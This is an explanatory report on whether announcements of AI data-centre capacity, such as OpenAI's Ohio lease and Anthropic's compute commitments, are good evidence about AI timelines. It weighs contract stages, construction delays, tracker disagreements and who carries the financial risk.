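# Whether compute-capacity announcements are reliable evidence about AI timelines

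## What is a compute-capacity announcement, and how could it be evidence about AI timelines?

A compute-capacity announcement is a public statement that a company will buy, lease or build computing capacity for artificial intelligence. Some are press releases, and others are contracts disclosed in company filings. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI took a 20-year lease on a data-centre campus in southern Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the planned size as 10 gigawatts. The chipmaker Nvidia will back the first phase with as much as $105 billion, according to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), and the first 800 megawatts should come online by 2028.

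Many people take compute-capacity announcements as a sign that AI is about to change the world. They reason that the buyers know better than anyone what the next models can do and are spending more than ordinary software sales could ever repay, so they must expect something extraordinary soon. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, published in autumn 2025, David Cahn (dcahn) of the venture-capital firm Sequoia argued that only artificial general intelligence (AGI) could justify the investments planned at the time. AGI is, roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and revised by human researchers, treats the big technology firms' investment as an implicit forecast. A LessWrong post, *The biggest bet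 in history*, adds that the large cloud companies can't just be talking, since they have paid for hardware that loses about a quarter of its value each year.

Cahn did not conclude that AGI was near. He imagined two curves, one for the probability of AGI implied by total data-centre spending and one for the probability that scientists would estimate from first principles, and he thought they were diverging. Part of his case is now out of date. He believed that progress in new models had tapered off, but Sarma and colleagues record top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, rising from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. His distinction still holds, though, because a purchase can reveal what the buyer believes even if that belief is mistaken.

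### Compute, gigawatts and the present scale

In AI, "compute" means the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to make models (training) and to run them for customers or for their own work (inference).

Companies usually state the size of a data centre as electric power. One gigawatt (GW) would supply around a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. The stated figure can mean either the power of the whole site or that of the computing equipment alone. The site total includes cooling and other overheads, and is typically about 1.3 times as large. This may be why the Ohio campus is listed as 10 GW in some reports and "roughly 8 gigawatts of computing capacity" in Deccan Chronicle, a ratio of 1.25.

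Power capacity also doesn't show how much computing the chips can do, because newer chips do more per watt. Epoch AI therefore converts mixed fleets of chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* sets this at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so a chip rated at twice that counts as two. Real workloads achieve less than these rated speeds.

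The largest AI data centre in operation is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a page current to November 2026. Epoch AI projected in June that the site would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026. Its predecessor, Colossus 1, held the record in September 2024 with 100,000. Over that period, the single-site record for computing capacity doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten. These rates imply that compute per watt at the record sites doubles about every two years, so a gigawatt promised for 2030 should hold several times the compute of a gigawatt today.

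A single site holds only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered to customers worldwide by late 2025, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the global stock tripled that year.

Capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, has grown too. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), after their third-quarter results Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned $720–740 billion of capex for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $135–145 billion at Meta and $170 billion at Microsoft. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the total close to $750 billion. Some of this spending is for things other than AI, but Epoch AI finds that US investment in data centres, hardware and networking doubled as a share of GDP, from 0.7% to 1.4% in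 early 2026.

At the typical cost Epoch AI gives, $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, filling 8 GW of capacity in Ohio would cost about $350 billion. Nobody has spent that money yet, so it matters what kind of promise an announcement contains.

### From press release to running chips

A project usually passes through several stages, and abandoning it grows more expensive as it goes.

| Stage | What exists | What walking away costs |
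|---|---|---|
| Press release | A stated plan | Some embarrassment |
| Letter of intent | Named parties and outline terms | Usually nothing under the contract |
| Grid request | A place in the interconnection queue, the list of requests to connect to an electricity grid | Fees, sometimes a deposit |
| Signed lease | A site, a landlord and a rent | Whatever the lease provides |
| Take-or-pay contract | A duty to pay for capacity, used or not | Up to the full price |
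| Construction | Foundations, buildings, cooling equipment | The money already in the ground |
| Powered site | Buildings with electricity | The same, plus the power equipment |
| Installed chips | Working compute | The fall in the chips' resale value |

One document can mix several of these. The infrastructure company Edgevana (2026) opened its November 2026 announcement by reporting more than $700 million of take-or-pay agreements, $7 billion of "contracted customer demand" and an "active pipeline" of over $20 billion. The take-or-pay figure is the firmest and the smallest, and it appears in the headline with the $7 billion.

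The best-known letter of intent, between OpenAI and Nvidia, dates from September 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Nvidia announce 10-gigawatt partnership for AI infrastructure* reported that the two companies planned at least 10 GW of data centres, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion. They still had to reach a final agreement, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Taps Nvidia in $100B Compute Pac* noted that the money would follow "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". The $100 billion was therefore the maximum total of a series of conditional payments, although many people understood it as an unconditional commitment.

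A company can do more to secure power than hold a place in the queue. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reportedly paid about $3.4 billion to secure 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*, though Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is accurate, a payment that large suggests the company wants more than publicity.

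The stages don't always happen in the same order, either. CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center* reports that the developer broke ground on a 60-megawatt site in July, before announcing a ten-year lease for it in November 2026. The company expects the site to enter service in spring 2027.

Some compute commitments are binding. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion through 2045 to compute and chip deals that it largely cannot back out of, according to the company prospectus cited in The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. By contrast, the capacity of about 3.5 GW in 2026 is what people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans expect it to have.

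People often confuse contracted capacity with operating capacity. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its 2029 goal of 10 GW in the United States, but that figure refers to contracted capacity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI had contracted 3 GW of it in the previous 90 days, which is too little time to build that much. To learn how much capacity is operating, outsiders have to look at the sites. Epoch AI does this by using satellite images to measure chillers and cooling towers, which are harder to hide than contracts.

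The lead time for compute capacity is the time between deciding to add it and being able to use it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about half a year for buying chips, one to two years for building a data centre, and two to three years for building a very large one with its power plant. A company that orders a new campus in 2026 is therefore betting on conditions in 2028 or 2029.

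### What a timeline is, and how far forecasters differ

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI capability arrives. People often report only the median year, which leaves out most of the information, so two people with a median of 2040 may give very different probabilities of arrival by 2030.

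Forecasts also aim at different targets. Three that Sarma and colleagues report give an idea of the spread:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years.
- Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the median date for AGI at about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020. The site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.
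- AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 gave a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task. When the survey asked instead about the full automation of labour, the median moved to 2116.

None of these is quite a forecast of transformative AI, and the last pair shows how much wording alone can affect a forecast. Sarma and colleagues separate the date when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from the dates when it is widely deployed and when society visibly changes. This matters for compute because a company may order data centres to serve customers with models much like the ones it already has. Such an order is evidence of what the company expects about deployment, but not of when the next capability threshold will be reached.

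### Two routes from a purchase to a timeline

An announcement can bear on timelines in two quite separate ways.

On the belief route, the purchase is a clue to what an informed buyer thinks. The buyer has seen unreleased models and internal results, which shape its expectations and so the size of its order, which the public then sees. How much the order reveals depends heavily on the stage of commitment. Anyone can publish a press release, whatever they believe, but a buyer that feigns optimism could lose money on a take-or-pay contract, because it must pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

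On the input route, more chips allow larger training runs, more experiments and more running copies of a model, so capability may arrive sooner than it otherwise would. This requires that somebody finishes the site and uses the chips for AI development, and that a lack of compute was holding progress back. If those conditions hold, the owner's opinions about timelines and reasons for building the site don't matter.

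Colossus 1 shows that compute can be an input to AI progress regardless of what its builders believed about timelines. SpaceXAI owns it, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user. Anthropic can use the chips equally well whether or not the builders' beliefs in 2024 were right. Similarly, if a cloud company builds for ordinary business customers and later rents the space to an AI lab, the project is weak evidence of what the company believed about timelines but possibly strong evidence as an input.

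Suppose a lab signs a binding contract for 2 GW and the grid connection never comes. The planned site adds nothing to capability, but outsiders can still infer from the contract what the lab was willing to risk. Delays and cancellations therefore directly weaken the announcement as evidence about compute inputs, but weaken it as evidence about the lab's beliefs only if the lab doubted from the start that the project would happen.

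Using an announcement as evidence of what someone believes about AI timelines requires knowing whose belief it reflects. Epoch AI points out that cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The Ohio project involves a tenant, a landlord and a chip supplier, and a landlord with a long, guaranteed lease doesn't need a view on AGI to take part.

Even a well-informed buyer can be unsure how much compute it will need. According to The Indian Express, Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic's need for compute had become a "cone of uncertainty", so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid. A company that has to order two or three years ahead picks one quantity from a broad range of possible needs, and outsiders see only that quantity.

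The headline size of an announcement is a poor guide to how much compute it will add as an input to AI progress in the near term. The first 800 MW in Ohio are a tenth of the roughly 8 GW announced. If the 800 MW covers only the servers, the site would draw about 1 GW in total, a level that Epoch AI in November 2025 expected five other campuses to reach during 2026. If AI timelines are short, the other nine-tenths would have little time to affect them.

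### How much one announcement should change a forecast

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying your earlier odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the odds you should hold after the observation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that you give a 30% probability to a short timeline, meaning transformative AI within five years. A company then makes a compute-capacity announcement, which you think it would make in 90% of futures with a short timeline and 70% of futures without one. Out of 100 possible futures, 30 have a short timeline and 70 don't, so the company makes the announcement in 27 of the first group and 49 of the second. The probability of a short timeline after the announcement is therefore 27/76, or about 36%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and your probability rises by about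 six percentage points.

If the company instead makes the announcement in only 30% of the futures without a short timeline, the counts become 27 and 21, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the probability rises to about 56%.

Most of the argument about compute announcements is over the second percentage, the 70 or the 30, which is how often a company would buy as much compute without expecting transformative AI. Raising the 90% to 100% in the first version lifts the answer only from 36% to 38%, so it helps little to show that a company expecting transformative AI would buy a lot of compute. Rivalry is one reason a company might buy as much without expecting it. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* argues that AI optimism drives the spending but is not its only driver, because the cloud companies compete in a tight oligopoly. In May 2026 Yarrow Bouchard made a similar point about revenue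 in a reply to the forum essay *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, arguing that rapid growth also fits an investment bubble, or useful but narrow products that never lead to AGI.

With the same numbers, the lack of an announcement is also evidence. If the company makes no announcement, 3 short-timeline futures and 21 others remain, so the probability of a short timeline falls from 30% to 12.5%. If a purchase is evidence for a short timeline, its absence must be evidence against one. When almost everyone expects the purchase, its absence is much stronger evidence than the purchase would be.

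It follows that the new probability can never exceed the old one divided by the probability you had given to the announcement. If you were 95% sure that the announcement would come, it can raise a 30% probability to at most 31.6%, however many gigawatts are planned.

The 2026 capex plans show how little a large announcement can add to what was already known. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the companies' combined plans at the end of October. By Fitzgerald's count, the same four companies had already guided to more than $640 billion in January and $720–745 billion in July. A reader who knew the July figures learned little new in October beyond a $5 billion rise in the bottom of Meta's range and a $5 billion cut at Microsoft, which blamed third parties for delivering capacity late.

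Announcements are also weaker evidence through the input route when forecasters already expect the growth, and many timelines assume that compute will keep growing. If Epoch AI's seven-month doubling continues to January 2028, the largest site would then have roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. The largest site on Epoch's June list for that date, Meta's planned Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, which is below the trend. A forecaster who had assumed the trend would have no reason to move their forecast earlier on hearing about Hyperion, and new plans would have to fill the gap just to keep the forecast where it was.

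Counting one deal several times causes the opposite error. Reports described the Ohio lease as a 10-gigawatt campus and as an 8-gigawatt one. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*, wrote that Nvidia was backing the first 5 GW, while Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, described a guarantee for an initial 4.25 GW and a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy. Someone who treated three such reports as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 30% probability of short timelines to 92%. The correct figure, if the deal warrants a ratio of 3 at all, is still 56%. Once you know of the lease, the second and third reports are about equally probable whether timelines are short or long, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

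Financing adds still more headlines. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes one part of Anthropic's expansion in which lenders provided about $35 billion for chips, with conditional support from Broadcom. Five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion for the data centres, with Google guaranteeing the rent owed by a firm called Fluidstack. Each of those parties has shareholders or creditors to inform, so a single decision by Anthropic to grow could easily be reported half a dozen times.

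A later stage of the same deal, such as a signed lease after a letter of intent, is further evidence because it removes some of the doubt about whether the deal was real. A reader who has already counted the letter should give the lease only the weight of the doubt it removes. Deals by rival companies are less closely linked than stages of one deal, but they aren't independent either. Each firm watches the others' orders, and Sarma and colleagues warn that the companies investing most are often those making the boldest claims about timelines, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other.

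## How much of the announced capacity is built, and how late?

Analysts who follow individual sites forecast that roughly half or somewhat more of the data-centre capacity promised for 2026 and 2027 will open on schedule. In 2025, the one full year with a measured result, only about a quarter of the expected capacity was delayed. The counts behind the 2026 headlines measure quite different things, and news reports confused several of them.

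### What the trackers counted

The most quoted estimate comes from Sightline Climate (2026), an energy-data firm that tracks 777 data centres larger than 50 megawatts, announced since 2024 and totalling 190 GW. In February, about 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. Because a large data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, the firm predicted that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would not come online by the end of the year.

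A site counts as late here if it did not open by the end of the calendar year it was promised for. A delay from January to November of the same year therefore doesn't count, but a delay from December to the following January does.

Latitude Media, which interviewed Sightline's analyst Olivia Wang, reported that the firm had tallied only nine cancellations, so nearly all of the shortfall was delay, although many headlines had turned the prediction into "delayed or cancelled". Wang said that smaller and newer developers are delayed most. She expected 2026 to be worse than 2025, because developers had planned the 2025 projects before the current shortages of labour and equipment.

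Press reports give the total as either 12 GW or 16 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, which relays a Bloomberg story, gives 12 GW as the capacity due in the United States, while Sightline describes its 16 GW forecast as global. The 12 GW is therefore almost certainly the American part of the same dataset, although neither source states this. TechSpot wrongly presented the 16 GW as American, and gave the capacity at the announced-only stage as another 16 GW instead of 11 GW.

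In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported an outlook from a firm called Currence that repeated the February figures of 777 sites, 190 GW, 16 GW, 5 GW and 11 GW. A reader could easily have mistaken this for a midsummer check showing that 11 GW still hadn't started.

SynMax, which analyses satellite images, found about 40% of US AI data center sites at risk of finishing more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, which relays a Financial Times report. SynMax looks for steps such as land clearing and foundation work, then compares them with permits, public statements and interviews. Tom's Hardware gives no sample size, so the 40% could be based on a dozen sites or on hundreds.

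One of SynMax's examples is a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. It was due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle both said the work was on schedule. Construction normally takes more than a year, so it is hard to believe that the whole campus was on schedule.

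MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), written by analysts at the research company GlobalData, reports that 526 of 583 projects announced in 2025, or 90%, had not begun construction. This is the most alarming figure but the weakest evidence of delay, because the article appeared in June 2026, about five to seventeen months after the projects were announced. GlobalData estimates that an AI data centre takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, so many of these projects would still be waiting for permits even if they were on schedule.

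GlobalData's ratings are more informative. It gave 31 of the 526 projects a high likelihood of reaching construction, 387 a medium one and 108 a low one. However, it set no deadline for reaching construction, and it counted a small project the same as a multi-gigawatt campus. It also found 149 projects from 2023 that still hadn't started, and that can't be because they are too new.

For the years after 2026, the most useful estimate is in Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Rystad, an energy-research firm, weights each project by its operator, customer and power supply. Of 300 GW announced in the US for 2027–2030, it expects 121 GW, or 40%. The share depends heavily on the date:

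| Planned opening | Announced | Expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 109 GW | 72 GW | 66% |
| 2029–30 | 191 GW | 49 GW | 26% |

Rystad publishes the totals and the 2029–30 figures, and the first row is the difference between them. Rystad also says that slow construction pushes nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 past its planned year. If that third comes out of the 72 GW, a little under half of the capacity companies announced for those two years will open on time. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) gives a similar figure of 50–60% on time for capacity scheduled over the next one to two years.

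According to the American Public Power Association, Goldman counted 6.4 GW of US capacity additions in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025, with 13.6 GW scheduled for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027. If only half of the 2027 capacity is added on schedule, that year's additions would still be more than twice those of 2025.

### The reply from SemiAnalysis

In June 2026 the research company SemiAnalysis, which sells its own site-by-site database of data centres, disputed the Sightline figure. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that over six months the company's forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies (hyperscalers) build themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for leased sites.

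SemiAnalysis argued that Sightline's list leans towards heavily publicised projects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be delayed. It also argued that most of the capacity Sightline flagged was in early-stage projects that were never going to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis dates such projects to 2028 or later and leaves the least probable ones out of its timelines.

SemiAnalysis gives the example of Data City, a 5 GW campus whose developer promised a first 300 MW in 2026. The project's website had little beyond a contact button, and SemiAnalysis found no news since the announcement and no sign of work in satellite images. A tracker that uses the developer's date will eventually record 300 MW as late, while SemiAnalysis will record no delay.

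Sightline and SemiAnalysis largely agree about the 11 GW with no construction, since neither expects much of it in 2026. Sightline counts missing the developer's date as a delay, whereas SemiAnalysis never expected the developer to meet it.

The main disagreement is over the 5 GW figure. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the top two hyperscalers' construction sites alone exceed it, even without counting projects by outside developers. Part of the gap may exist because Sightline lists only projects announced since 2024, which leaves out older campuses that are still adding buildings and anything companies build without announcing it.

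Sightline's own prediction also suggests that its construction count is too low. If 50–70% of the 16 GW opens in 2026, that is 8 to 11 GW, but only 5 GW was under construction in February. The other 3 to 6 GW would have to go from announcement to operation in about ten months, faster than the 12 to 18 months the firm calls typical. Either the prediction is too high or the firm missed some construction. Another research firm, BloombergNEF, admitted that it had underestimated the capacity installed in 2025, according to Utility Dive.

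None of this proves SemiAnalysis right about the total. If a forecast changes by only 1% in six months, its makers met no surprises, but it could still have been wrong from the start. Knuhtsen and colleagues also claim to have "successfully predicted" that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. They wrote that in June, before the outcome was known, and their prediction had matched only CoreWeave's own guidance. SemiAnalysis, which wrote the reply, also profits if readers distrust free estimates.

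The Sightline and Rystad rates apply to press releases because they start from what companies announce. SemiAnalysis forecasts what it thinks will be built, so cutting its forecast by 30–50% for delays would discount for them twice.

### Why Texas has requests for nearly five times its peak demand

The speculative projects are easiest to see in Texas. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large new users, over 87% of it for data centres. Texas's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the requests as phantom data-centre demand, which would leave roughly 46 GW of real data-centre projects.

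Developers don't know in advance which site will get power and permits first, so they pursue many at once, as Latitude Media explains. A developer who wants one 1 GW campus but applies in five places adds 5 GW to the total requested. Other requests come from people who have land and hope to find a tenant. A site with a grid connection is worth money in itself, and some firms now do nothing but sell or lease such land.

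Requesting a grid connection also costs little compared with building a data center. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 now requires proof of control over the site and a study fee of at least $100,000, and speculative filings have started to slow. But at Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, $100,000 is about 1/440,000 of the cost of a 1 GW campus. Rystad Energy reports that from January 2027, new contracts in Virginia will require a 14-year commitment and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a gigawatt.

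A request for power backed by $1.5 billion is much better evidence that somebody expects to use the power than one backed by $100,000, however many gigawatts the $100,000 requests add up to.

### Measuring a data centre from above

Company dates are unreliable and grid requests are even less reliable, so outsiders try to measure the sites themselves. Epoch AI dates the start of a site from the first visible land clearing or construction, confirmed by satellite images or local permits. Once a building has a roof, Epoch allows 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If the images still show no cooling or power equipment by then, Epoch postpones the opening date until the equipment appears.

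Cooling equipment also gives an estimate of a site's size. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the heat a site can remove limits the computing it can run. The estimate is rough because a cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on its fan speed. Epoch AI says the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice its estimate, so a site it puts at 1 GW might be anywhere from 500 MW to 2 GW.

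In practice the method seems to do better. Where Epoch AI could make a second estimate from other evidence, such as the number of chips, the two differed by at most a factor of 1.5. It knew the real cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates for those were almost exactly right.

Dates are uncertain too. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days if the weather is clear, but sharp ones come irregularly, and a permit shows a project at only one moment. By the time a filing shows that a site has passed 1 GW, it may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, and others when its chips start work. The gap can be long enough that switching definitions would move a site across SynMax's three-month threshold.

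### Three sites

A campus in New Jersey shows that a project can be very fast and still late. DataOne, a developer with no earlier data centre in the US, is building it for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 it promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. It planned to finish the first 50 MW phase in four months by using precast and prefabricated parts.

According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the walls went up remarkably fast, but the mechanical and electrical equipment took far longer, and some suppliers delivered late. The first 25 MW was ready around October. A satellite image from 15 December showed the second batch of chillers still being installed, so the site had about a quarter of the capacity promised for the end of the year. SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50 MW phase was complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months. It calls that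 very fast by industry standards, but any tracker that relied on the developer's dates would have counted the project as badly delayed.

Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, was delayed by years despite having a strong customer and plenty of money. Construction was publicly scheduled to start in late 2025 and operations in late 2026. The campus was to generate its own electricity at two separate gas power plants, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter federal rules apply. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.

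Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and chose fuel cells, which pollute much less. But the fuel cells also need gas, all of which was to come through one pipeline that didn't exist yet. The State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Federal energy regulators then objected that a historic-preservation approval was missing, and in May opened a full review. On 10 June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis had moved its estimate for first power to 2029.

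By October, Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, invoking a contract clause on events outside a company's control, to protect itself financially if the project is late or fails. The Week's *Data centers* adds that first-time developers are building almost half of the US pipeline, so inexperience explains many delays, though not this project's.

OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion of a data center campus in Abilene, Texas. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* describes two working buildings and six more due in 2026, for a total of about 1.2 GW. The companies had considered expanding to around 2 GW. According to Bloomberg, as cited by TechRadar, they dropped the expansion because of trouble with financing, delays in getting power and changes in OpenAI's demand forecasts. A winter storm had also knocked out the site's liquid cooling for several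 days and soured relations with Crusoe, which runs the site's infrastructure.

OpenAI's Sachin Katti gave a simpler explanation, that the company had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere. If so, losing 800 MW at Abilene doesn't reduce OpenAI's total. Meta was reportedly discussing a lease of the abandoned expansion, and if it took the site, the world would lose no compute. Because companies can move capacity or hand a site to a new tenant, a count of cancelled sites doesn't show how much capacity was lost.

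### Local opposition and the November 2026 elections

By 2026 local opposition was stopping many data center projects. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites figures from Heatmap, a news and data company, showing that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of planned investment that year after sustained local protest. Half of that was cancelled in July, August and September. About half of the projects that met such opposition during the year were cancelled.

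The $260 billion in cancellations looks very different from the nine cancellations that Sightline counted in February, but protest grew in the seven months between the two figures. Most of the cancelled money had also not been committed yet. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that opposition often stops proposals that exist only on paper but rarely stops those that have financing and equipment. Developers also withdraw before a vote and apply again in a friendlier county, so some of the $260 billion will reappear under another name.

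On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data centres, Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. They also won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures about them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres*.

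The Wall Street Journal originally reported what this meant for 2027 plans, in a story republished by Hindustan Times as *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. A person familiar with the conversation told the paper that, by the next morning, senior leaders at OpenAI were discussing whether they would have to reset expectations for the company's data-centre capacity in 2027. The story doesn't report a decision. Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, said on a podcast that roughly 25–35% of the next year's US build-out could be at risk. The same story says that Texas, Georgia and Ohio hold more than 40% of planned US capacity, but that many approved projects will continue.

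Two days later OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the expansion would go ahead, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. She was raising money from investors in a falling market that week, so it would have been hard for her to say otherwise.

Rystad Energy went through the projects and found a much smaller effect than Gerstner did. Most of the pauses that politicians have promised would stop only projects that still need approval, and these make up 16% of the planned capacity Rystad expects. The main uncertainty is Texas, where the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has pledged a new pause on permits from 19 January:

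- With no new pause, about 1 GW is delayed nationwide.
- With a pause until new rules take effect in September 2027, which Rystad considers most likely, the delay is about 3 GW.
- If agencies then take six to eight months to issue approvals, where Rystad assumes two, it rises to about 7 GW.
- If the pauses last another year, it exceeds 10 GW.

Even in the last case, the US would have about 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, and most of the missing capacity would open by the end of 2030. Ordinary slowness in construction delays far more capacity. Rystad expects the lasting effect to come from rules like Virginia's, which make it expensive to reserve grid capacity and so affect speculative projects most. If those rules spread, companies will announce less, and a larger share of what they announce will be built.

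### Discounting an announcement by stage

A reader can apply this to a single headline by splitting the announced capacity by how far along each part is. For example, if a company announces 10 GW for a given year, 4 GW might be under construction, 3 GW under contract and 3 GW announced only in the press release.

| Stage | Capacity | Chance of opening on time | Expected on time |
|---|---|---|---|
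| Under construction | 4 GW | 90% | 3.6 GW |
| Contracted | 3 GW | 50% | 1.5 GW |
| Announced only | 3 GW | 10% | 0.3 GW |
| Total | 10 GW | | 5.4 GW |

The three chances are illustrative, because the published rates either combine all stages, like Goldman's 50–60%, or split projects by date, like Rystad's. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, comes closest to giving a rate by stage. In its most cautious scenario, described in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, most projects under construction are operating by 2030, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. Using 25% for the contracted part lowers the total from 5.4 GW to about 4.7 GW. SynMax found that 40% of building sites are running late. If only 60% of the capacity under construction opened on time, the total would fall to 4.2 GW.

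The mix of stages matters at least as much as the exact chances of finishing on time. Another company might also announce 10 GW but have only 1 GW under construction, with 3 GW contracted and 6 GW merely announced. At the original chances, it would be expected to finish 3 GW on time, a little over half as much as the first company.

The 5.4 GW is also an average that may never occur. If each of the three parts is a single site that either opens on time or doesn't, and the sites succeed or fail independently, there is a 45% chance of getting exactly 7 GW on time, about a 40% chance of exactly 4 GW, and a 4.5% chance of the full 10 GW. But the sites aren't independent, since one transformer shortage or state-wide pause can delay all of them. This makes both very good and very bad years more likely than calculated here.

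## Who is bound to pay, and who loses if demand does not come?

Anthropic has signed contracts to pay about $900 billion for compute, but if its customers left, it would run out of money long before paying that much. Its suppliers, their lenders and a few guarantors would bear much of the remaining loss. You need to know who would lose money on a compute order, and how much, to infer anyone's beliefs from it.

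### What a buyer has to believe

Suppose a company is considering ordering $10 billion of compute. If enough paying customers come, it will make a profit of $15 billion. If they don't, the capacity will be useless to it. If the company can cancel for free, it should place the order even if it thinks success is very unlikely, because it has nothing to lose.

If the company must pay the $10 billion whatever happens, the order makes sense only if the company thinks the chance of success is above 40%. At exactly 40%, the expected gain (0.4 × $15 billion) equals the expected loss (0.6 × $10 billion). Outsiders who see the binding contract can therefore infer that the company is fairly optimistic, but they can infer almost nothing from an order it can cancel without penalty.

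Now suppose the chip supplier guarantees $8 billion of the payment. The buyer can then lose only $2 billion, so a 12% chance of success is enough to justify the order. If the supplier stands to earn $2 billion when the project succeeds and lose $8 billion when it fails, it needs at least an 80% chance of success to justify the guarantee. The order is the same size as before, but it is now mostly evidence of what the supplier believes.

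To succeed, a compute investment only needs enough paying customers. A company might expect them because it thinks transformative AI is coming, or because it thinks it can sell much more of what it already sells.

### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic is the best case to study because it had to disclose its obligations before selling shares to the public. It published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. An amendment of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). This replaces the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had disclosed eight days earlier.

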